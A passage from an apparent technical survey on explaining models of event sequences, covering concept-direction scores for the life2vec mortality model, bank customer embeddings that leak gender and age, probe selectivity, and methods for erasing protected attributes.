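| XGBoost alone | 0.5025 |
| Recurrent network alone | 0.3529 |

The differences between the first four are too small to distinguish from chance, and three further tests on earlier periods gave the same result. Agreement was slightly higher for frauds that XGBoost caught than for those it missed. In random pairs of one caught and one missed fraud, the caught one had higher agreement 58% of the time. When the two models made different decisions, XGBoost tended to be right if agreement was high. The original rule, however, gave the network more weight in such cases. Uddin suggests that agreement marks payments that are easy for both models. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

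The experiment was a hard test of the idea, because the network was so much worse than XGBoost that any sensible rule would give it little weight. Agreement between two models of similar quality might be more useful. The attributions also came from different methods with different baselines, so some of the disagreement probably had nothing to do with the models.

Consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model either. When Uddin retrained the models from different starting points, the network's explanations changed the least, although it was the worst at finding fraud. Its explanations were also less faithful than XGBoost's. Replacing the ten highest-ranked inputs removed 38% of the effect behind the network's fraud scores, compared with 56% for XGBoost. The original study had called the network's explanations unstable, but it used a different explanation method and defined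 stability differently.

### Readable models and written descriptions

Schools could avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to interpret directly. Swamy and colleagues did this for early dropouts, because a logistic regression on two weeks of grades predicted their failure well enough. For the remaining students, a simple model would have been less accurate. In the first signal processing course, recurrent networks had on average 26.8% higher balanced accuracy than traditional methods.

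However, explanation methods can disagree even about a readable model. The invented model with quiz hours and videos fits in one sentence, yet it led to four different explanations. Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods disagreed about logistic regressions. But when the model is readable, a student or teacher can work out why the explanations differ.

*ClickSight* (2026) instead describes the student's behaviour. A language model receives the click record, a description of the course software and definitions of learning strategies from earlier research. For each strategy, it selects and analyses the relevant clicks and judges how closely the student followed the strategy. It then combines these judgements into one description. A second language model, calibrated against experts' ratings, grades the results. A teacher can check the description against the clicks, but it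 doesn't explain why a separate model predicted that the student would fail.

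## Danish life records and the concepts a model has learned

Feature attribution assigns credit to individual items in a record, such as an enrolment or the hours a student spends on quizzes. Some questions are instead about a property of the whole person, such as being a manager. A manager's record may contain hundreds of payslips and changes of address, and no single entry shows how a model treats managers in general. Researchers can look for such a property in the embedding, where a concept direction separates people who have it from people who don't.

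The best-known use of this method on life histories is life2vec, a model that predicts whether a Danish resident will die within four years. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues built it from national registers to explore how predictable individual lives are (*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, 2024).

### Turning a life into 280 numbers

The model uses records from 2008 to 2015. The labour register has an entry for each taxable income, with details such as the job, industry, municipality and amount. The health register has an entry for each hospital contact, with the diagnosis and its urgency. Savcisens and colleagues converted every detail into a token from a vocabulary of 2,043. They sorted incomes into 100 levels and shortened diagnoses to 704 broad codes. An income entry for somebody who files and copies documents contains the token POS_9210 for the job and other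 tokens for the industry, municipality and income level.

Each event also includes the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. The history starts with the person's sex, month and year of birth, and Danish or foreign origin. Histories are limited to 2,560 tokens, so the earliest events are dropped from the roughly 1% that are longer.

The model learned the structure of these records in pretraining, before it was trained on any outcomes. In one task, the researchers picked 30% of the tokens in a history, hid most of them, replaced a few with random tokens, and trained the model to predict the originals. In the other, they swapped the order of events in about a tenth of cases and trained the model to detect the change.

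This produced an embedding for every token. The model received the 100 income levels as arbitrary labels, yet it arranged them in the correct order. Three copies of the model, trained from different random starting points on separate data, arranged the tokens similarly, with rank correlations of about 0.66 between their sets of distances.

Savcisens and colleagues then trained the model to predict deaths among people aged 35 to 65. The model calculates a vector for each token in its context and combines these vectors in a weighted average to produce one embedding of 280 numbers per person. A small network turns the embedding into two outputs, one for death and one for survival. Because this training also changes the embedding, a version trained to predict emigration would produce a different embedding for the same person.

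The model's outputs are probably far from a person's real chance of dying, though they look like probabilities. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, training used roughly equal numbers of people who died and people who did not, whereas few people of this age die within four years.

### What a score of 0.41 means

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, since a model that predicts survival for everybody is nearly always right. Savcisens and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts all four combinations of prediction and outcome:

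$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of deaths that the model predicts, $FN$ the deaths it misses, $FP$ the survivors it expects to die, and $TN$ the survivors it classifies correctly. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The following invented results for 1,000 people give 0.41:

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
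| Model predicted death | 32 | 68 |
| Model predicted survival | 18 | 882 |

These predictions are right 91.4% of the time. Predicting survival for everybody would be right 95% of the time but score 0. In this example, about two thirds of the people predicted to die survive, even with a score of 0.41.

The published scores include a correction for people who emigrated or disappeared from the registers, because nobody knows whether they died:

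| Model | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 |
| Recurrent network | 0.369 |
| Simpler neural network, using yearly token counts | 0.340 |
| Logistic regression, using yearly token counts | 0.149 |
| Life table, using only age and sex | 0.059 |

Savcisens and colleagues report that life2vec outperformed the next-best model, the recurrent network, by 11%. When they retrained life2vec without health records, it scored 0.319, and without details of jobs, industries and employment status it scored 0.375, so each kind of record adds information that the other lacks.

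Some deaths are hard to predict from any such record. Of the five people who died even though their embeddings were in or near a region that the model associated with survival, two died in accidents, one of brain cancer, one of cervical cancer and one of a heart attack.

### How to find a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed the method for photographs. They asked, for example, whether stripes make a network more likely to recognise a zebra. For life histories, the procedure is as follows:

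1. Label people according to whether they have a property, such as a managerial job.
2. Fit a probe, here a linear classifier, that separates the two groups' embeddings with a flat plane.
3. Take the vector at right angles to the plane, pointing towards the managers. This is the concept direction $v$.
4. For each person in a test group, measure how the model's output $f$ changes when the embedding $h$ moves a tiny step along $v$.
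5. Calculate the share of people for whom the output rises.
6. Repeat the procedure with groups chosen at random, and check whether the managers' score differs from the random ones.

Steps 4 and 5 correspond to

$$S(h)=\nabla f(h)\cdot v,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\text{number of people with } S(h)>0}{\text{number of people}}$$

where $\nabla f(h)$ is the gradient of the output at that person's embedding.

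Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the line $0.6h_1+0.8h_2=2$ separates managers from everybody else. Somebody at (2, 2) gets 2.8 and falls on the managers' side, while somebody at (1, 1) gets 1.4 and falls on the other. The concept direction is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient differs from person to person because the network is not linear:

| Person | Gradient of the death output | Sensitivity $S$ |
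|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.50, −0.25) | −0.30 − 0.20 = −0.50 |
| B | (−0.40, 0.20) | −0.24 + 0.16 = −0.08 |
| C | (0.10, −0.20) | 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10 |
| D | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |

Moving towards the managers raises the death output only for person D, so the score is 0.25.

For each property, Savcisens and colleagues took 3,000 people with it and 5,000 without, refitted the classifier 1,000 times on resampled data, and calculated gradients for 10,000 other people. According to the supplement, the final step was to average the sensitivities. But the published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the team presumably calculated the fraction that were positive, as Kim and colleagues do.

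### Properties that push towards death or survival

The paper reports these median scores:

| Property | Score for death | Score for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Machine operator | 0.955 | 0.128 |
| Skilled manual worker | 0.946 | 0.171 |
| Mental or behavioural diagnosis | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| Infectious or parasitic diagnosis | 0.499 | 0.328 |
| High income | 0.407 | 0.838 |
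| Managerial job | 0.320 | 0.795 |
| Random group | 0.375 | 0.567 |

Savcisens and colleagues conclude that a high income or a managerial job pushes the model towards predicting survival, while being male, doing skilled manual work or having a mental health diagnosis pushes it towards predicting death.

They also mistakenly describe a score near 0 as no effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that a score near 0 means a mostly negative influence and a score near 0.5 means a neutral one. If a score near 0 meant no effect, being male would have no effect on the survival output, even though its score of 0.001 is the most extreme in that column.

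The comparison with random groups matters because their scores are not centred on 0.5. Kim and colleagues test whether a score differs from 0.5, and by that standard an infectious diagnosis has no influence on the death output. Compared with the random groups' median of 0.375, however, it pushes the output slightly towards death.

Random groups also produce widely scattered scores. The paper's chart shades a range around the random median to mark scores that show no contribution. The width of this range appears to come from the variance of the random scores, which is 0.12 for death and 0.13 for survival. But the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is about 0.35 in both cases. A range of one standard deviation either side of the median would run from 0.03 to 0.73 for death and from 0.21 to 0.92 for survival. Only the scores for being male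 and the two kinds of manual work fall outside these ranges, so the evidence on income, managerial jobs and mental diagnoses is much weaker than it looks in the chart.

The significance tests don't remove this doubt. With 10,000 scores per property, a test can detect a small shift even when many random directions give equally extreme results. The 1,000 classifiers for each property also draw on data from the same 8,000 people, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result.

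Counting only positive cases also ignores the size of each sensitivity. In the invented example, person B's −0.08 counts the same as person A's −0.50, though a slightly different direction could reverse B's vote. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that more random examples made scores steadier at first, but that the improvement often stopped because some sensitivities stayed close to zero. Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the vote approaches 0 or 1. With $\alpha=5$, the votes in the example are 0.01, 0.34, 0.31 and 0.90, which average 0.39 instead of 0.25.

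### When properties go together

Skilled manual workers and machine operators are mostly men, so their high scores may partly reflect the model's response to sex. Even a slight overlap between the two concepts can have this effect. Suppose the first number in an embedding encodes sex, the second encodes manual work, and the death output depends only on the first, with a gradient of (0.5, 0) for everybody. Sex slightly helps a classifier identify manual workers, so the fitted direction might be (0.10, 0.99). The sensitivity is then 0.05 for every person, which gives manual work a perfect score of 1.0 even though the death output does not depend on manual work at all.

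Such a tilt is likely in practice because Savcisens and colleagues used a classifier that penalises large weights, and this penalty tends to spread the weight over related numbers.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such concepts entangled. They point out that a score for one concept then includes the effect of the other without the analyst noticing. They also found that the comparison group can change what a direction means. Savcisens and colleagues compared manual workers with random people who lacked that label, about half of whom were presumably women. Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier on two specific groups instead. Comparing male manual workers with male office workers of the same age would remove much of the influence of sex and age, though differences in income and education would remain.

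Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested how much correlations between concepts can distort their measured importance. They trained a skin-cancer network on photographs in which a microscope lens often appeared with melanoma, then audited it with photographs in which a timestamp often appeared alongside the lens. No training photograph contained a timestamp, so the timestamp's importance should have been zero. With ordinary concept directions, it received between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, depending on the audit data.

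Their own method attributed less than 1% of the variation to it. The method considers all the listed properties together, calculates how much of the variation in the embeddings each one explains, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest. It also reports how much variation is left unexplained. Applied to life2vec, it could show whether manual work still matters once sex is included. But if the model relied on both, assigning the shared variation to sex would understate the role of manual work.

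### Why the scores do not explain a death or a decision

Like a feature attribution, even a clean concept direction describes the model, not the causes of death. A low income may predict death only because illness reduces earnings. Moving along the income direction may also give an embedding that no possible life history would produce.

The scores are also a poor guide to any one person. For a mental diagnosis, the median score of 0.62 means that the direction did not raise the death output in more than a third of cases. In the invented example, a report to person D based on the score of 0.25 would state that the model treats managers as safer, even though moving towards the managers raises D's death output.

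For individual histories, Savcisens and colleagues used attention weights and saliency, a score based on the gradient for each token. The supplement illustrates both with part of the history of a person who survived and had a death output of 0.23. Sick leave raised the output, while an outpatient visit and work in manufacturing lowered it. The manufacturing result need not conflict with the scores for manual workers, because the industry also includes office staff and a pattern that holds for a group may not hold for each member.

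Savcisens and colleagues write that the attention weights confirm their findings about concepts. This excerpt is too little evidence for that, and they consider saliency more meaningful than attention. The supplement's saliency formula, like the gradient scores in Pandey and colleagues' benchmark, never gives a negative number, so the signs in the illustration must come from a further calculation. Masking the sick leave and rerunning the model would be a more direct check.

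Savcisens and colleagues do not want anybody to use life2vec for decisions about individuals, and their article rules out automated individual decisions and profiling. The model's documentation lists its fairness constraints as "None". The team calls for an audit of fairness and explainability before anyone uses the model even to inform public policy.

An audit might start with the study's results. The supplement reports that the model performs worse for older people and that its performance differs greatly between people born in Denmark and people born abroad, perhaps because the data contains far fewer people born abroad. The article describes better performance for women, but the supplement calls the results for the two sexes similar. All these comparisons use the corrected Matthews score, so an auditor would still have to calculate each group's false positive rate.

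### Later models of life histories

Several teams have since built similar models and interpreted them in different ways. *Life Sequence Transformer* (Cabezas and Montorsi, 2025) describes a model trained on about 1.65 million Italian work histories. The model continues a record one token at a time, so a researcher can cut a woman's record before her first maternity leave and generate a career without that leave.

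They checked whether such invented careers reproduce effects that economists can estimate from real ones:

| Effect | Real data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers' income, first three years | −25.1% | −22.6% |
| Mothers' income, first ten years | −11.0% | −13.4% |
| Extra months of unemployment support for those over 40, comparing people within one year of that age | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, comparing people within 12 years of that age | 8.3 | 8.9 |

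The model reproduced the average cost of motherhood fairly well but missed the sudden increase in support at age 40, which comes from a legal rule that affected fewer than 1% of the histories. The close match in the last row is weaker evidence, because a 12-year range combines the rule's effect with the general rise in support as people age. These tests concern group averages, so they don't show that the alternative life generated for a particular woman is right. Cabezas and Montorsi warn against using such models to decide who receives benefits without human oversight.

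*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025) turns the records of 6.9 million people into short texts and predicts who will move to another municipality. The paper offers little interpretation of its models. A two-dimensional map shows people who moved clustering in certain areas, but its embeddings come from a separate language model, so it explains none of the predictions. A comparison of inputs is more informative. The same type of network reached a balanced accuracy of 73.9% with the yearly events and 70.0% with only a starting profile, so the events helped a little. Stark and colleagues intend their models to be used to study populations, not to classify individuals.

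In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on a German survey that had followed 65,606 people for up to several decades. They masked events and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next one. Accuracy fell most when they masked events between the ages of 20 and 25, by about 12% relative to complete histories. The article's text identifies the start of military service as the most important type of event, but its chart ranks retirement first. The model had been trained on histories with masked events, so the gaps were not a new kind of input.

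The model also reproduced the higher incomes of graduates and the fall in women's earnings after childbirth. Liu and colleagues emphasise that nobody gave it rules about these gaps, but they trained it to estimate people's recorded incomes from their events, age and sex, so it could have learned the gaps from the survey. They acknowledge that the gaps could also have come from stereotypes in the text used to train the language model beforehand. Replacing the words for male and female with neutral codes before training it on the survey would help to distinguish these sources, because the model would then learn any difference between the sexes mainly from the survey.

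## What banks' customer models encode about age and gender

Savcisens and colleagues ruled out using life2vec for decisions about individuals, but banks are now building similar models for that purpose. A bank trains such a model on the records of all its customers and can reuse each customer's embedding for credit scoring, fraud detection and marketing. If the embedding reveals a customer's gender or age, all these decisions could depend on it, even if nobody gave the model that information.

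### One model for many decisions

Banks have usually built a separate model for each decision, but Revolut's PRAGMA is meant to replace several of them. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include payments, activity in the app, trades and messages from the bank. As with life2vec, they trained the model to fill in hidden parts of each history. The hidden part could be a single detail, a whole event or every value of one field.

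To predict outcomes such as defaults, Revolut either fits a simple linear model to the finished embeddings or trains a small set of extra weights, equal to 2–4% of the model's size. The extra weights gave better results on all six main tasks. This is how the largest version compared with the bank's specialised models:

| Task | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Picking out the few customers who default | +130.2% |
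| Credit scoring | Ranking defaulters above other customers | +12.4% |
| Fraud detection | Share of flagged cases that are fraud | +16.7% |
| Fraud detection | Share of frauds caught | +64.7% |
| Product recommendation | Ranking of products | +40.5% |
| Money laundering | Combined measure of accuracy and cases caught | −47.1% |

The money-laundering test used only a linear model on the embeddings. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to PRAGMA processing each customer separately, while laundering shows up in the connections between accounts.

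Revolut published only relative changes because it considers the absolute figures commercially sensitive. A gain of 130% could mean a rise from 0.10 to 0.23 or from 0.30 to 0.69, so outsiders can't tell how good the model is. They also can't tell how many honest customers it flags, or whether that number differs between men and women.

Burakov lists similar models from the digital bank Nubank, the card company Visa, and Starling Bank, which has trained its model on 15 billion transactions and plans to deploy it in 2027. Outside auditors cannot probe these models because, according to Burakov, none of these companies, nor Revolut, has released its trained model or tested it on public data.

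### What the published accounts say about explanation and fairness

Ostroukhov and colleagues report no test of explanations or fairness. They mention that regulation limits which features a bank can use for certain decisions. A shared embedding makes these limits harder to enforce, because information that helps choose an advertisement also reaches the credit score in the same list of numbers. Their examples of customer attributes, such as subscription plan and region, do not include age or gender, but the model might infer both from the events.

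Burakov's EventGPT can be inspected, and the paper includes a small analysis of its attention. Traced back through the layers, the attention was typically spread over about 102 of a client's 219 events, with only 2.4% on the latest one, so a list of those events would explain little to a customer.

Even with an open model, anonymised data can prevent a fairness audit. In the data behind EventGPT, four fixed attributes of each client's account appear only as codes, so an auditor can't tell whether any of them is gender or age group. When Burakov removed these attributes from a model based on hand-built features, its ranking accuracy for one of the bank's four products fell by 0.036.

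Wu and Huang (2026), in *CADENCE*, object that general-purpose embeddings are "opaque to credit policy". They work at Slope, which lends to small businesses, and their model makes predictions that a loan officer can read. For each of a business's regular payers, it gives the probability that the next payment will arrive on each of the next 200 days, and the probability that no payment will arrive in that time. In a test on real applications, replacing older features with these predictions raised Slope's approval rate by 18.2% at the same rate of losses. The officer can compare a prediction with the date a payment actually arrives, but the credit model that turns the predictions into a decision still needs a separate explanation.

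### Two scores for what an embedding contains

*Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026), from Sber, Russia's largest bank, is the most detailed public study of what such embeddings contain. It examines which readable features an embedding already contains and which it lacks. A language model writes code for candidate features, such as the time between a customer's first and last transactions, receives two scores for them, and repeats the process for five rounds.

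The alignment score measures how well the features predict the embedding. If $z_i$ is customer $i$'s embedding, $\bar z$ is the average embedding, and $\hat z_i$ is what a small collection of decision trees predicts from the features alone, the score is

$$A = R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i-\hat z_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2}$$

A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

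The utility score measures how much the features improve the prediction of an outcome $y$, such as whether the customer will leave the bank:

$$U = \mathcal{L}(z,y)-\mathcal{L}([z,g],y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, first with the embedding alone and then with the features $g$ added. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.46, the utility is 0.04. A positive utility suggests that the embedding lacks useful information. A utility of zero could mean either that the embedding already contains the feature or that the feature is irrelevant to the outcome. Sakhno and colleagues therefore count a feature as already encoded if its utility is about zero and its alignment is also high.

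To find what the embeddings lack, they also predicted the features from the embedding, instead of the embedding from the features. They call both results alignment, but the two can differ widely. Suppose an embedding consists of 100 unrelated numbers that vary equally, and a feature is identical to one of them. The feature then explains only 1% of the variation in the embedding, while the embedding predicts the feature perfectly. A low score for predicting the embedding from gender would therefore not show that gender is missing. To check that, an auditor has to predict gender from the embedding, which is what a probe does.

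### Blind spots

Sakhno and colleagues tried to recover 43 features from three kinds of embedding, using three months of transactions from customers of Rosbank, another Russian bank. The embeddings came from CoLES, which learns to give similar embeddings to different parts of the same customer's history; NTP, which learns by predicting the next transaction; and LLM4ES, a language model that processes transactions as text.

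Each kind had different weaknesses. CoLES captured shop categories well, with an $R^2$ of 0.816, but transaction timing poorly, at 0.327. NTP was best on general activity, at 0.942, but reached only 0.272 on shop categories. LLM4ES was best on timing, at 0.524, which still leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

The team then redesigned how CoLES takes in amounts and times:

| Features recovered from the embedding | Original CoLES | Redesigned CoLES |
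|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 0.451 | 0.484 |
| Categories | 0.816 | 0.687 |
| Timing | 0.327 | 0.608 |
| Other features | 0.897 | 0.870 |

The redesigned version recorded timing much better but categories worse. It also predicted slightly better which customers would leave.

Auditors can use these gaps to question an explanation. If a credit model's only input is an embedding that barely records timing, the model is unlikely to have refused someone because of when they were paid. But a low $R^2$ shows only that one particular model could not recover the feature from the embedding, and a more powerful one might.

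### Recovering gender and age from transactions

Sakhno and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict customers' gender and age group from the frozen embeddings. They treated this as a standard test of the embeddings' usefulness, not as a privacy or fairness problem. The public gender data covers 8,400 customers and the private data covers millions.

| Embedding | Gender, public data | Gender, private data | Age group, public data | Age group, private data |
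|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLES | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.645 | 0.743 |
| NTP | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.540 | 0.736 |
| LLM4ES | – | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.692 |

The gender figures are AUCs, although the paper doesn't label the measure for the private data. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_w n_m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

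Here $i$ runs over $n_w$ women, $j$ runs over $n_m$ men, and $s$ is the score for being a woman. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three men score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89, about the same as Sber's result. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels only four of these six people correctly, so an AUC of 0.89 doesn't mean that 89% of guesses are correct.

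Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5 however many women there are, so both CoLES results for gender are far above chance.

The age figures are accuracies, and their chance level depends on the number and size of the age groups, which the paper doesn't give. With four equal groups it would be 25%. The weaker embeddings put a rough upper limit on the chance level, because a classifier can always guess the largest group. NTP scored only 0.540 on the public data, so the largest group there probably contains no more than about 54% of customers. CoLES is therefore probably at least ten percentage points above chance on the public data and, by the same reasoning, at least five points above it on the private data.

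Similar results go back to at least 2018. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, examined a film recommender trained only on people's viewing. They predicted users' gender from its embeddings with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for guessing "male" for everyone. They also predicted which of seven age groups each user belonged to with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the largest group.

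### Why leaving gender out is not enough

The public gender data contains only the times, types and shop categories of transactions. The embeddings still revealed gender, because men and women tend to spend differently. When Sber's language model designed features to predict gender, about 45% of them concerned amounts and 40% concerned categories. When it designed features to predict age, about 65% concerned patterns of activity.

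A model can therefore treat men and women differently without receiving their gender. Suppose 60% of women and 10% of men shop in a certain category, and a lender's model refuses 20% of the customers who shop there and 5% of everyone else:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Shop in the category | 60% | 10% |
| Refused, among those who shop there | 20% | 20% |
| Refused, among those who do not | 5% | 5% |
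| **Refused in total** | **14%** | **6.5%** |

The lender refuses more than twice as many women as men, although it treats everyone with the same shopping habits alike. The justification for this depends on whether those habits predict default. An auditor needs to know customers' gender to notice the difference.

Resheff and colleagues go further and argue that any meaningful recommender must leak such characteristics. Their proof holds only if the predictions contain more information about people's choices than remains uncertain once their gender is known. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would watch a film, with equal numbers of each. Knowing someone's gender reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.97 bits, so in this case the proof applies only to a recommender that is wrong no more than about three times in 1,000. Real systems don't come close to that, so the measured leaks are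 much better evidence than the theorem.

### What a probe proves

If a probe can predict gender from the embeddings, they contain information about gender. But the pretrained model may not represent gender itself, because the probe could be combining hundreds of faint clues.

Hewitt and Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which concerns language models. Alongside the real task, such as identifying parts of speech, they gave the probe a control task with meaningless labels. In a typical control task, each distinct word gets a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. Knowledge of grammar is no help with that, so the probe has to memorise the words. The difference between the results is the probe's selectivity:

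$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose a large neural network gets 95% on the real task and 85% on the control, while a linear probe gets 93% and 68%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points, compared with the neural network's 10. Its success is therefore better evidence that the language model itself represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy on this task.

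Sakhno and colleagues used CatBoost, a powerful collection of decision trees, and report no control task for gender or age. The random labels in such a task would have to follow something that customers share. If each customer were given a random gender, no probe could predict the label of a new customer, because each customer appears only once.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which of a model's internal states lead to success when copied elsewhere. Because success also depends on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. A bank could likewise shuffle gender among customers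 of the same age and region, and any advantage over that control would have to come from something other than age and region.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity on control tasks as a sign that a model genuinely encodes a property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the random labels in these tasks can't be learned from the embedding. An embedding that identifies each word also makes it easy to look up that word's random label. One probe in the paper reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its result on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite.

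A powerful probe may still be the right choice for a fairness audit. If the bank's credit model is also a collection of decision trees, it can extract gender from the embedding as CatBoost did. A linear probe would be enough only if the credit model were linear.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

Neither a powerful probe nor a control task shows whether a decision depends on gender. A removal test addresses this by taking the information out of the embedding and checking whether the score changes. The simplest version uses the concept direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of the embedding $h$ that lies along it:

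$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose a customer's embedding is (2, 1) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then $v\cdot h$ is 2, and the altered embedding is (0.8, −0.6). Two linear models could react to this quite differently:

| Model | Weights | Total before removal | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Credit | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A probe would find gender equally easily in both models because they share the embedding, but only the credit model relies on the gender direction.

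Even this result should be interpreted cautiously. As with the concept scores for life2vec, other information, such as spending on children's clothes, may lie along the same direction, and the test removes that too. The altered embedding may also be unlike any the credit model was trained on.

An unchanged score doesn't prove equal treatment either. The fraud model above could still flag more women if the information it does use is more common among them.

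### Attempts to erase gender and age

A bank might try to remove protected attributes from the embedding permanently, so that no later model can use them. Resheff and colleagues did this by training the recommender against a second model that tried to guess each user's gender and age. At each step they updated a user's embedding $p$ as follows:

$$p \leftarrow p-\alpha\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{films}}}{\partial p}-\lambda\sum_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial p}\right]$$

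Here $L_{\text{films}}$ is the error in recommending films, $L_k$ is the error in guessing attribute $k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Because of the minus sign before $\lambda$, the update moves the embedding in the direction that makes the guesses worse, while the second model is trained to improve them.

Afterwards, none of eight types of classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the largest group. This doesn't rule out remaining demographic information, because accuracy can miss information that AUC would detect. If a classifier gave every man a 0.8 probability of being male and every woman 0.6, it would label everyone male and get 71.7% right, the same as guessing, but its AUC would be 1, the maximum. Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee, and that other classifiers had recovered demographic information from texts after similar treatment.

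Sakhno and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training of CoLES. The penalty, called HSIC, compares every pair of customers and is high when people with similar embeddings also tend to share the attribute:

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

In this formula, $K$ holds the similarities between the embeddings of $n$ customers, $L$ holds the similarities in the attribute, $H$ subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

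The penalty lowered the $R^2$ for predicting shop categories from the embeddings by 17.9 percentage points, and for predicting amounts by 22.2 points. The AUC for predicting which customers would leave fell by about 1–2%. The team presents the penalty as a way to protect sensitive attributes, but did not test it on gender or age. Those may be harder to erase, because clues to them are spread across many kinds of spending.

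Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, used the same penalty for gender and checked what remained. Their method divides the embedding into two parts. It pushes information about gender into one part and lets the classifier see only the other. They then tried to recover gender from the part the classifier sees, where 50% is chance:

| Data | Probe | Ordinary model | After FairSplit |
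|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Linear | 98–99% | 50–64% |
| Photographs of faces | Neural network | – | 89–97% |
| Census records | Linear | 71.7% | 60.5% |
| Census records | Neural network | 79.1% | 78.5% |

Most of the information was still there, but in a form that a linear probe could not detect. For example, suppose the embeddings of two women are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of two men are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two numbers gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 for gender. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for both women and −1 for both men, which separates them perfectly.

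Hidden information of this kind can affect even a linear decision. If a bank adds up the two numbers, the women score 2 and −2 and the men both score 0. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 1 would approve one woman and no men. Shkabrii and colleagues' proof for linear classifiers limits only the difference in average scores, so it doesn't rule out such cases.

FairSplit did make decisions more equal. On the census records, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 19.4 percentage points to 1.0, with a moderate loss of accuracy. On photographs, the gap in predictions that a face was rated attractive fell from 52.8 points to 18.3. Applying the penalty to the whole embedding, as Sber did, left a gap of 26.6 points. When a neural network made the final decision, FairSplit's gap was 23.1 points, probably because the network could use some of the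 gender information that remained. A bank that erased gender for use with a linear classifier would therefore have to test again if it switched to a more powerful one.

Age may be more difficult than gender. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests a pretrained model designed for fairness on American income records. For age, simpler models trained with fairness constraints balanced accuracy and equal error rates better than the pretrained model did. Like FairSplit, the pretrained model works with single records rather than histories, so neither result shows how well erasure would work on years of transactions.

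Completely erasing group information would also force some prediction errors when the groups' outcome rates differ. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a proof that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their actual outcome rates minus the difference between their predicted rates. In the earlier lender example, 90% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. An embedding with no trace of the group would lead to equal approval rates, so the two error rates would have to add up to at least 30 percentage points.

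Finally, erasing gender requires accurate gender labels. When Shkabrii and colleagues deleted 30% of the gender labels from the photographs used in training, the gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points. When they made 30% of the labels wrong, the gap was 53.1 points and the benefit disappeared. A bank that has never recorded its customers' gender could not use this method, and would struggle to check whether its model treats men and women equally.

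## Whether explanations are equally accurate for different groups

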